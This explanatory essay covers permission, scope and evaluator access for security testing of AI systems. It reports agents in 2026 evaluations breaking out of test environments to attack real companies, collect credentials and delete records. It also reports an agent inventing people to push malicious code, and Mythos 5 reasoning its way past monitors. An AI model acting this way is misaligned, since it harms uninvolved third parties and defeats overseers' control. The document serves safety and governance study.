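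OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report vulnerabilities, and sets the detailed rules through its bug bounty programme. It also runs a network of outside red-teamers, but it selects the members and commissions their work, and some work only five to ten hours a year. Researchers who want to choose their own question and start immediately have to rely on the public rules.

Outside the AI companies, safe harbours are less common than HackerOne suggests. HackerOne claims in its guidance that most organisations with a disclosure programme provide one. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programmes on the platform and found HackerOne's standard safe harbour on 29 per cent of them. The author makes an AI testing tool, and some of the remaining owners may have written their own version. A stricter count by diostatus (2026), an anonymous website, found only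 one Fortune 100 company with a full safe harbour that explicitly invited testing. Only 22 of its grades came directly from policy text, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, a researcher would be unwise to assume that a company with a disclosure page has agreed to a test.

### CodeWall and McKinsey

On 28 February 2026, an automated AI agent run by the security start-up CodeWall broke into Lilli, an internal chatbot at the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall claims in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that the agent started without a password and within two hours could read and change the whole live database. It says the agent could access 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall told McKinsey on 1 March and published its account on 9 March.

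McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and told The Stack, a technology news site, that it had fixed the flaw within hours. The Decoder reported that the fix came within a day of the warning, which fits CodeWall's own timeline. McKinsey also said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that CodeWall, or anyone else without authorisation, had accessed client data.

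The two accounts can both be true. CodeWall's large figures describe what its agent could have opened, while McKinsey's statement is about whether anyone actually opened client data. CodeWall does say its agent retrieved employees' identifiers and read individual employees' search histories, but McKinsey may not count those as client data. Both companies also had reasons for their choice of emphasis, since CodeWall ended its article by inviting customers to get in touch and McKinsey had clients to reassure.

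CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that his company had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which in his view "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". Neither side quoted the policy's terms in these accounts. Price added that CodeWall had requested safe harbour when it reported the flaw, which suggests some doubt about whether the company was already covered. McKinsey's staff later corrected a draft of CodeWall's article and agreed on a publication date, but cooperation after a test is not consent to it. McKinsey's statement referred to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party". Read strictly, the word "other" implies that CodeWall was unauthorised, though the press office may not have intended a legal judgement.

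CodeWall wrote that its agent had suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's disclosure policy, while Price said he had prompted a model to find high-profile organisations with such policies. In either case, people at CodeWall then decided to launch the agent, so they needed permission just as they would have for any other tool. The chatbot raises no special problem here either, because the weaknesses were in ordinary software and a conventional security policy could have covered them.

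A disclosure policy could therefore permit an agent to enter a live system, provided the owner had invited testing of that system. The usual terms are much less likely to let the agent continue once inside. Under the model rules in Longpre and colleagues' paper, a researcher who comes across other people's data must stop testing immediately. IBM (2025) does not authorise testing that compromises data or copies it out. BCG, one of McKinsey's competitors, bars researchers from accessing any third party's data and excludes such data from its safe harbour. McKinsey's terms may be more generous, but its clients, like the hospital's patients, had not agreed to a test.

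CodeWall says the agent accessed only the minimum needed to confirm each vulnerability, determine its scope and impact, and document the evidence. CodeWall's own account makes that hard to accept. The agent's log recorded "WOW!" when the first real employee identifier appeared and "This is devastating" when the full scale became clear, so the agent kept measuring after it reached real people's data. An owner will want to know how much was exposed, but McKinsey could have worked that out from its own records once it knew about the flaw.

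CodeWall also boasted that there was no human in the loop. HackerOne advises researchers to ask the owner before doing anything borderline, but nobody at CodeWall was supervising the agent closely enough to ask. On the published facts, McKinsey's policy may have authorised the first entry, depending on its wording, but it probably did not authorise the continued search through live data unless it was unusually broad.

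CodeWall's best defence is that its test found a problem that, according to Price, McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed for more than two years. An owner that wants this kind of help can invite it on terms written for automated agents. The hospital, for example, could allow agents to test a copy of its assistant with fictitious patients, and require a named person to watch each run. On the live assistant, it could require the agent to stop at the first real patient's record and leave the hospital to find out how many more were exposed.

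## Scope: what the permission covers

A rule that an agent must stop at the first real patient's record belongs in the scope agreement, which has room for more detail than a letter of authorisation. The NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues includes a template for rules of engagement, in which both sides write down their assumptions and the risks before they get to targets and techniques. This step is more than a formality, because most of the tests that went wrong in 2026 did so because of an assumption that nobody had checked.

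### The usual clauses

The list of targets should identify each system by its network address as well as its name, since two systems can share a name. Anything not on the list is out of scope. A separate list of exclusions is still useful for systems that the testers will probably encounter, such as the hospital's live calendar.

The clause on methods should deal separately with social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access. A receptionist who gives her password to a caller claiming to be from the IT department has exposed a weakness, but she may feel humiliated or be blamed. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand whether it wants this kind of test.

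Testers get their own accounts, but they often find other people's passwords during the work. The scope should specify whether they may use such a password or must record it and ask first. The hospital should also leave the assistant's settings unchanged between the agreed test dates, because otherwise the findings will cover two different systems.

The NIST template calls for rules on how testers collect, store, send and destroy data. It also calls for conditions for halting a test, and a plan in case the test damages the network or a real attacker strikes during it. A real attack is a serious possibility because staff who know about the test may dismiss the alarms an attacker sets off as the testers' work. The testers therefore need a number to call at the hospital, the model company and the cloud company.

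The testers might find things they weren't planning to look for, such as a real patient's data, traces of an earlier break-in or a flaw in another company's product. The scope should specify whom to tell about each of these and how soon. If the testers find unprotected access to live records, they should report it by phone that day rather than wait for the final report.

### What an AI system adds

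The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, divides the work into four areas: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure around it and its behaviour while running. A conventional scope covers the infrastructure well but the other three areas poorly.

| Part of the system | Why an ordinary scope misses it | What to write down |
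|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The attack is ordinary language, and results vary from one attempt to the next | The kinds of request testers may make, the number of attempts, and who pays for the usage |
| Retrieval, meaning documents the system looks up before it answers | A planted document stays in the store and can reach real users | Which store testers may add to, and who removes the additions |
| Memory, meaning what the system keeps between conversations | One attack can change the result of the next | When to wipe the memory, and who checks |
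| Tools | A reply can set off a real action, such as an email | Which tools work, which are dummies, and who may receive anything |
| Agents | An agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list them in advance | Where it can connect, how long it may run, and who watches |
| Model updates | The developer can replace the model during the test | The version under test, notice of any change, and which attempts to repeat |

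Test content left in a system's document store or memory can affect real users after the testing ends. For example, if testers add a parking page with a hidden instruction to the hospital's document store and forget to remove it, the assistant could later obey that instruction when it looks up parking for a real patient.

The appointment assistant is an AI agent if it books visits without asking anyone, and the testers may use another agent to attack it. When the scope doesn't address a situation, a human tester can stop and ask, but an agent may carry on at once. A scope for agents therefore has to rely on limits that work without anyone's judgement.

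The hospital often can't control model updates. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time. Where that isn't possible, the testers can record the model version with each attempt and repeat the successful attacks after an update.

### A short scope for the appointment assistant

The hospital and its testers might agree on this:

1. Targets: the duplicate of the appointment assistant and the systems connected to it.
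2. Off limits: the live assistant and calendar, real patients' records, the model's weights and the cloud company's own infrastructure.
3. Methods: testers may send messages with buried instructions, add up to 20 pages to the duplicate's document store, and try to open or change a fictitious patient's bookings. They may not deceive staff or flood the assistant with traffic.
4. Accounts: the two fictitious patients in the annex. Testers record any other password they find and do not use it.
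5. Dates: 8 to 19 March, from 08:00 to 18:00.
6. Model: the version in use on 8 March. After any change, testers repeat every attack that worked.
7. Agents: one at a time, with a named person watching. The duplicate's memory is empty at the start of each run.
8. Data: testers keep their logs encrypted and delete them 90 days after the final report.
9. Stop: at once if real patient data appears, if anything leaves the duplicate, or if a contact at any of the three organisations asks.
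10. Unexpected finds: a phone call to the hospital's security lead within an hour.

The problem is the phrase "the systems connected to it" in the first line, by which the hospital means the duplicate's calendar and message store. Suppose the engineer who built the duplicate copied the live settings, including a link to an outside laboratory where patients book blood tests. The testers follow the link and attack the laboratory's booking system. The first line appears to permit this, and the exclusions don't mention the laboratory because nobody drafting them thought of it. The stop condition comes too late because it applies only once something has left the duplicate.

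A better first line would name the assistant, calendar and message store, with their addresses, and add that being able to reach another system does not put it in scope.

### How 17 deployers settled what to test

Deciding what belongs in a scope usually takes longer than writing it. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, 17 organisations worked through this decision for generative AI applications they had already put into use. They included banks and a hospital. The organisers, the non-profit AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, the government agency that set up the foundation, paired them with 16 specialist testing firms.

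The organisers let each pair choose its own tests, based on what its application was for and which failures would matter. In their report that May, the organisers advised others to spend time on this choice at the start. They also warned that ready-made test data seldom suits a particular application, so a deployer should expect to help create some.

Testers learned more when they could examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, so a scope should grant access to those steps. Using one language model to grade another's answers saved labour, but people had to check the grades.

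The pilot led to a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models and, in July 2025, to a permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The pilot's deployers and testers were volunteers, and much of the testing looked for wrong or unreliable answers rather than security weaknesses. The pilot is good evidence that deployers and outside testers can agree on what to test within a few months, but much weaker evidence about simulated attacks, where a mistake in the scope can harm someone outside the agreement.

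### Tests that left their scope in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs for similar cases. Each run is a single attempt by a model at a task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500, in which versions of its model Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations.

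All three incidents happened in or around test environments from the security firm Irregular. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, which meant finding a piece of secret information on another machine in a made-up network. The companies intended Claude to attack only simulated machines, and Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew of the open connection until the review.

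In one incident, the made-up target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

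The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, four days after starting its review. When it published on 30 July, it had reached only two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth incident to the earlier three. It dates from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The September paper also reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records during its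 attack, which makes that attack look worse than it did in the earlier account.

Stop conditions normally let the owner halt the tester, but the January case showed that an automated tester also needs a way to halt itself. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to quit, but the exercise provided no way to do so. It then attacked a third party's machine, collected credentials, viewed one person's personal information and changed system settings.

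Other developers had also used Irregular's environments. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July about a model that attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The model found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way.

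Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all its customers' disclosures to one evaluation scenario and argues that they were "not materially separate incidents". Irregular says its engineers looked for real companies with the scenario's fictional name but missed a little-known domain. That is plausible, but the claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. An open internet connection could well be the common cause of all the incidents. But break-ins with a shared cause are still separate incidents, as Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

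Irregular says it ensured the affected parties were notified but doesn't give dates or a total. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. At that rate, staff who read a sample of transcripts would most likely see nothing wrong.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had turned internet access on deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

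This test had a clearer written scope than Irregular's. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, but it did not tell them what they could and could not do with that access, or instruct them to leave real people alone. AISI says such instructions had not clearly been necessary with earlier models, and admits it was slow to revisit that judgement as models became more capable. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its scope, although agents broke the limits in other runs where they had what they needed.

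AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and staff shut down the runs within about an hour of discovering them. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. Before publishing, it also notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and worked with the company to inform the users the model had contacted.

In each of these tests, the developer had agreed to have its model tested, but the organisations and people the model interacted with had not agreed to anything.

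### A scope on paper and a scope in the network

A written scope lists what is permitted, while an enforced scope makes everything else unreachable, for example through a firewall that blocks every unlisted address. A written scope is usually enough for human testers, because they can phone the owner when in doubt and risk prosecution if they go too far.

The 2026 incidents test how well written instructions alone keep AI agents within scope. None of the four prompts in Anthropic's cases stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says that in the scenario with the name clash, the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both can be true, because instructions can give a target's address without forbidding the model to look elsewhere. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it had reached was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it was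 reachable and had the right name. The hospital's testers could reason about the laboratory in the same way.

Clearer wording would have helped with Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 barely changed its actions when given stronger signs that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

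Anthropic also built a mock exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their figures may overstate what they would do on the real internet. An owner would still be unwise to rely on a prompt instruction to keep a model within scope.

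Both organisations have moved towards enforcement. AISI is adding network controls to the simulated networks it uses for these tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Internet access will need a reason each time. On 1 October, AISI described further security changes and said some work remained. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's new rules for outside testers require isolated environments without internet access, continuous monitoring and a check on whether each task is possible. Before the test, testers must also have the model look for holes in the environment under close human supervision.

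Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they occur, reliably caught such behaviour. This favours monitoring a model's actions over monitoring its explanations for them.

The hospital wants to know whether one patient can read another's messages, and the testers can answer that inside a closed copy. Irregular argues that a test without internet access may understate the danger, because attackers use the internet. That is a fair objection when measuring what a model could do for a criminal, but less so for the hospital. The copy's firewall could allow only the three listed systems and the model company's service, which the assistant needs in order to reply. Before the first run, the testers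 should try to reach an outside address of their own and confirm that they fail.

Enforcement can also fail. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. When enforcement fails, whoever is watching can still use the written scope to identify which actions to stop.

### Whether a customer can find out later

Irregular's customers learned about the open connection months after some of the runs. A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, proposes contract terms for such cases. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, listing the test environment version, the network rules in force, the targets and which safeguards were on or off. It would have to notify every customer whose runs had used a faulty configuration, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Customers could also ask the evaluator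 to check their past runs for the fault and report the result.

Anthropic's experience strongly supports the first of these terms. Its July search covered only the runs it believed could have had internet access, and it missed the January incident because other runs had access too. An accurate record of each run's connections would have identified those runs at the start. Without one, the company ended up searching 481 million transcripts, which few customers could do even if they had the transcripts.

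Evaluators can also review their past evaluations. By 31 August, METR (2026) had carried out an initial scan of its own and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. AISI is auditing its past tests.

The record is useful only if it shows what actually happened. Irregular and Anthropic both thought the machines were isolated, so a record copied from the plan would have stated "no internet access", and every faulty run would have been cleared. The commentary rightly specifies the "effective" network rules, but a contract should define the term. The evaluator should test the connection at the start of each run and log every outside address the run contacts.

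A second weakness is that the evaluator decides which faults are material enough to trigger the duty to notify. An evaluator that reports a fault may lose customers and give a prosecutor evidence. Irregular has not published a total, even under public pressure. The contract could reduce the evaluator's discretion by listing faults that are always material, such as any unplanned connection to the internet.

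The proposed terms also protect only the customer. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted had no contract with anyone involved, so the terms should require the customer to share what it learns with any outside party its test may have reached.

With those changes the proposal is worth adopting. It adds little burden to a small test, and a hospital is less likely than a large developer to hear about a fault informally. But it conflicts with the usual promise to destroy test data. Under the hospital's draft scope, the logs are deleted 90 days after the final report, while Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. The hospital could keep the 90-day limit for anything that contains messages and require the testers to hold the rest (the model version, the network rules and the outside addresses contacted in each run) for two years.

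## What access evaluators need, and what it puts at risk

A scope sets out what testers may attack. Their findings also depend on how much of the system the owners let them see, but more access gives people more chances to steal, damage or leak something. Owners and testers therefore have to negotiate access, and they often mean different things by the word.

### Access, information and time

An evaluator who complains of poor access may mean that she cannot look inside the model, lacks information about how it works, or has too little time to test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates these problems into model access, model information and evaluation time.

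Model access is what evaluators can do with the model. With black-box access, they can send it text and read its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or the ability to train it further. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the internals.

Model information is what the developer tells evaluators about its training data, the settings in which the model runs, its own test results and its safeguards. Developers may share very little of this. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but evaluators have to trust that it is true.

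Extensive access of one kind does not make up for having none of another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation that followed the intrusion at Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed beforehand. They could study what the agents had done, but they could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would do the same thing again in the same position.

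### What evaluators can do at each level

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies and written reasoning, saved checkpoints, a version without refusals, filters switched on or off | The system's standing instructions and tools, the topics covered in training, the design and performance of the filters, statements about the developer's own tests | Finding obvious weaknesses with existing tests |
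| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's examples, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, the filters' verdicts | The methods behind the developer's tests, details of tool connections and running settings | Measuring rare behaviour, drawing out abilities the model does not normally show, testing filters more precisely |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients, training towards a goal the evaluator defines, the filters themselves | The make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | Searching the internals for hidden behaviour, checking the developer's claims against its records |

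The authors pair AL1 and AL2 with at least 20 business days of testing, and AL3 with more.

Extra access, such as access to a model's log-probabilities, can save testers work. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose the model behind the hospital's assistant starts its reply to a buried instruction with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who sees only replies would have to send the message about 3,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a reply at least once. A tester with log-probabilities could get the probability of "Sure" from a single attempt, though she would still need to find out how the reply continues.

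At AL3 the evaluator also sees activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Gradients show how the output would change if those numbers, or the weights, changed slightly. The evaluator can use gradients to search for a message that defeats the model's safeguards instead of guessing.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with much greater abilities than their predecessors, and AL3 where the decision to release depends on the results. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, but they relied on public documents and could have missed private arrangements.

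The labels are also less precise than they seem. The paper describes AL1 as "minimal information", yet AL1 includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which the paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure. AL1 includes these details because evaluators in Europe are expected to check whether safeguards work.

### What the European Code asks for

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are excused if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if they cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts.

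The Code calls for "appropriate" access and gives three standards that could meet the description. Charnock and colleagues match each of them to a level:

- "Best practice" means what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. The authors equate it with AL1, and treat AL1 as the least a signatory can offer.
- "The state of the art" means the forefront of research and technology. They equate it with AL2, since developers have at various times let outsiders fine-tune models or see log-probabilities.
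- "More innovative" methods go further still, and correspond to AL3.

This is the authors' interpretation, and they warn that meeting one of the first two standards may not satisfy the Code. The Future of Life Institute lists activations and gradients among the Code's examples of adequate access, while Charnock and colleagues consider full access to both beyond the state of the art. The two readings are compatible if developers can choose whichever example suits the test, but then a developer could usually choose the least burdensome one.

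Tying the minimum standard to accepted practice has another weakness. If every developer gives outsiders little access, that becomes the accepted practice, and every developer meets the standard.

None of this binds the hospital, which did not train the model. The hospital may still benefit, because the model company's evaluators can examine things that customers will not see.

### Why evaluators want a version without refusals

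Suppose the hospital's testers send the assistant a hidden instruction to copy out another patient's messages, and it replies that it can't help. The model may not have worked out how to open the messages, it may have known how and refused, or it may have tried and been stopped by the hospital's access settings. Only the last case would show that the settings work.

A developer can remove the ambiguity by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. It can also switch off the filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. If the model then tries to open the messages and fails, something other than refusal training or those filters is protecting the patients.

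Developers' own evaluators need this version for a similar reason. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may be unable to plan one, or it may do so when the request is reworded. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) quotes the research group ARC, which wanted auditors to have whatever an attacker would have after stealing the model. A thief with the weights could train the refusals away, so on this view a test that leaves them in place doesn't measure what the thief could do with the model. Evaluators also need the ordinary version, because customers use it.

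A dishonest evaluator could ask the helpful-only model for real help with an attack, so a model company might reasonably refuse to give that model to a security firm that a single hospital has hired. In that case, the testers can run a simpler test by logging in to the message store with the assistant's own account and requesting the other patient's messages directly. This tests only the access settings, without involving the model.

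### Accounts, logs and tool permissions

That workaround depends on a kind of access that AL1 to AL3 mostly leave out, because the levels were designed for models. NTIA notes that evaluators will often need the software that lets them run a model in its "functional environment". For the appointment assistant, three things matter most.

Test accounts let the testers act as the two fictitious patients. An administrator-side account is also useful for checking what really happened to a booking.

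Logs show what the assistant did, which may differ from what it told the patient. It might open the wrong record and then reply "I can't help with that", or claim to have cancelled a visit when it did nothing. A tester who sees only the conversation would miss the first fault and report the second as a successful attack. A useful log lists every document the assistant looked up, every tool it used and with what instructions, and every message a filter blocked.

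A list of tool permissions shows what each of the assistant's accounts can read, change or send. Testers may find the worst weakness in this list before they send the assistant a message. For example, if the calendar account can delete any patient's visit, an attacker could delete visits with a single successful instruction hidden in text the assistant reads. The list also helps testers choose what to attack, which saves days of guessing.

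The hospital controls all three and can grant them without asking the model company. Doing so carries some risk, because logs can contain real patients' messages and the permissions list would show an intruder what the system can reach. Using a duplicate with fictitious patients largely avoids exposing real patients' messages.

### Does more access give better findings?

The argument for giving evaluators access to the model itself goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, testers who see only replies can try a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their assumptions shape which ones they try. They may also misidentify what caused a reply because they do not know how the developer designed the model. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted evaluators to have white-box access and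 background information, such as how the developer trained the model.

Casper and colleagues expected developers to object that outsiders would steal the weights. They answered that a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators examine the model through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues repeat much of this case, but Casper co-wrote their paper, so it is better read as a development of his argument than as independent support for it.

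An experiment the following year seemed to support his view. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems used in its own training, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

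The result rests on one unsuccessful team. The successful teams could both look inside the model and read its training data, which counts as information in the scheme above. The game therefore cannot show whether they needed to look inside the model or whether reading the training data would have been enough.

### Three audits with the resources varied

Goyal and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the available computing power. They varied all three and measured how well the audit worked at each combination. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to answer the audit's question from the information about the model available to it. They measured the probe's computing power by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

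| | Measuring unfairness | Detecting swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Least access | The yes-or-no prediction | The yes-or-no prediction | The text of the reply |
| Most access | All three hidden layers | All three hidden layers | Hidden layers at six depths |
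| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the unfairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier offers early appointments to 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Greater access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

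Simple sampling explains most of this. An auditor who estimated that gap of 0.15 from decisions about two people in each group would typically be off by about 0.5, which makes the estimate worthless. With 50 people in each group, the typical error falls to about 0.1. The decisions already contain the information she wants, so she mainly needs more of them.

The second task dealt with cheating by the developer. An auditor asks how the model treats one person, and the developer reports the model's answer for someone else. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar person whom the model treated in the opposite way with about the same confidence.

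The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A probe that was given only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had, because a "no" looks the same whether it is false or honest.

Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, and access to the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer closest to the input added 0.05, plausibly because it still carries traces of the person the model really assessed. Even with these gains, the average was only about 0.7, though it includes runs with very small probes and runs with very few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

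The lie-detection task used existing transcripts in which four open models had either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer further back added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with the full 3,000 transcripts.

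### Where one resource can replace another

The lie-detection results are the clearest example of a trade-off between data and access to hidden layers. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, it scored 0.90, so the extra data almost made up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. On Mistral, one of the models tested, extra data could replace the hidden layers altogether.

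Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. Ten months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had written that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". The two groups disagree less than these statements suggest, because Charnock's group was thinking of weaknesses such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger. Evaluators are unlikely to find the trigger by chance with any realistic number of queries. The swapped-answers task shows the same kind of limit, since no quantity of yes-or-no predictions helped. Charnock's group also concedes that log-probabilities can partly offset a short testing period, because they reduce the number of attempts evaluators need.

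How well extra queries can substitute for deeper access to the model depends on whether its answers contain the evidence. For the hospital's question, they mostly do. If one patient can read another's messages, the leak will appear in a reply or a log, so the hospital's testers would probably gain more from a higher message limit than from seeing the model's activations. An evaluator who suspects that a developer has tampered with the results should insist on seeing more of the model.

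More access can even make probes perform worse. With all the data and access available, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. In one of these other kinds, a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. Performance on this kind peaked when the probe was given a summary of the log-probabilities, and fell slightly as hidden layers were added. With the most data, probes on two of the models did no better than chance.

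This is probably because more information lets the probe learn the peculiarities of its examples. In this case, it may have learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie, rather than one that is lying. An evaluator who had tested her detector on only one kind of lie could have deep access to a developer's model, find nothing, and give an assurance that means very little.

### From small models to commercial ones

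The classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and have three small hidden layers, so there is no reason to expect their error figures to apply to a commercial chatbot. The reasoning about where the evidence lies can still carry over. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which model produced it, whatever the model's size.

The open language models are much closer to commercial ones, and the benefit of full access differed between them. The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma from the text of the reply alone. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. A regulator who set the required level of access by studying Gemma would give auditors of a model like Mistral too little.

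Anyone can download an open model and run it, so the researchers knew the activations were genuine. On a closed model, the developer would normally supply the activations, and an auditor who suspects cheating would have to question those too. Goyal and colleagues argue, reasonably, that activations from many layers are harder to fake than one answer, but they did not test a developer that tried to fake them.

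Their method also overstates, in places, what an auditor could achieve. Their trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs at each combination, chosen by its score on the test data, whereas a real auditor gets one attempt and has no correct answers to check it against. The probes learned from examples already labelled as honest or false, which an evaluator of a new model may not have. But a better method might find more with the same access, so the figures are not an upper limit on what an audit can achieve.

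### What the owner stands to lose

Hurel and colleagues look at the same bargain from the side of the company that grants access. Their study, published in May 2026 by RUSI, a British defence think tank, covers closed frontier models and sorts the dangers into seven categories:

- Model theft: somebody takes the weights, or trains a copy on large numbers of the model's answers, a method known as distillation.
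- Capability reconstruction: somebody learns enough about how the developer works to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: somebody alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: somebody gets round the safeguards and leaves the model as it was.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive material leaks by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an outsider gets hold of an evaluator's password or access key.
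- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the test, and somebody uses it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as an outcome of the others.

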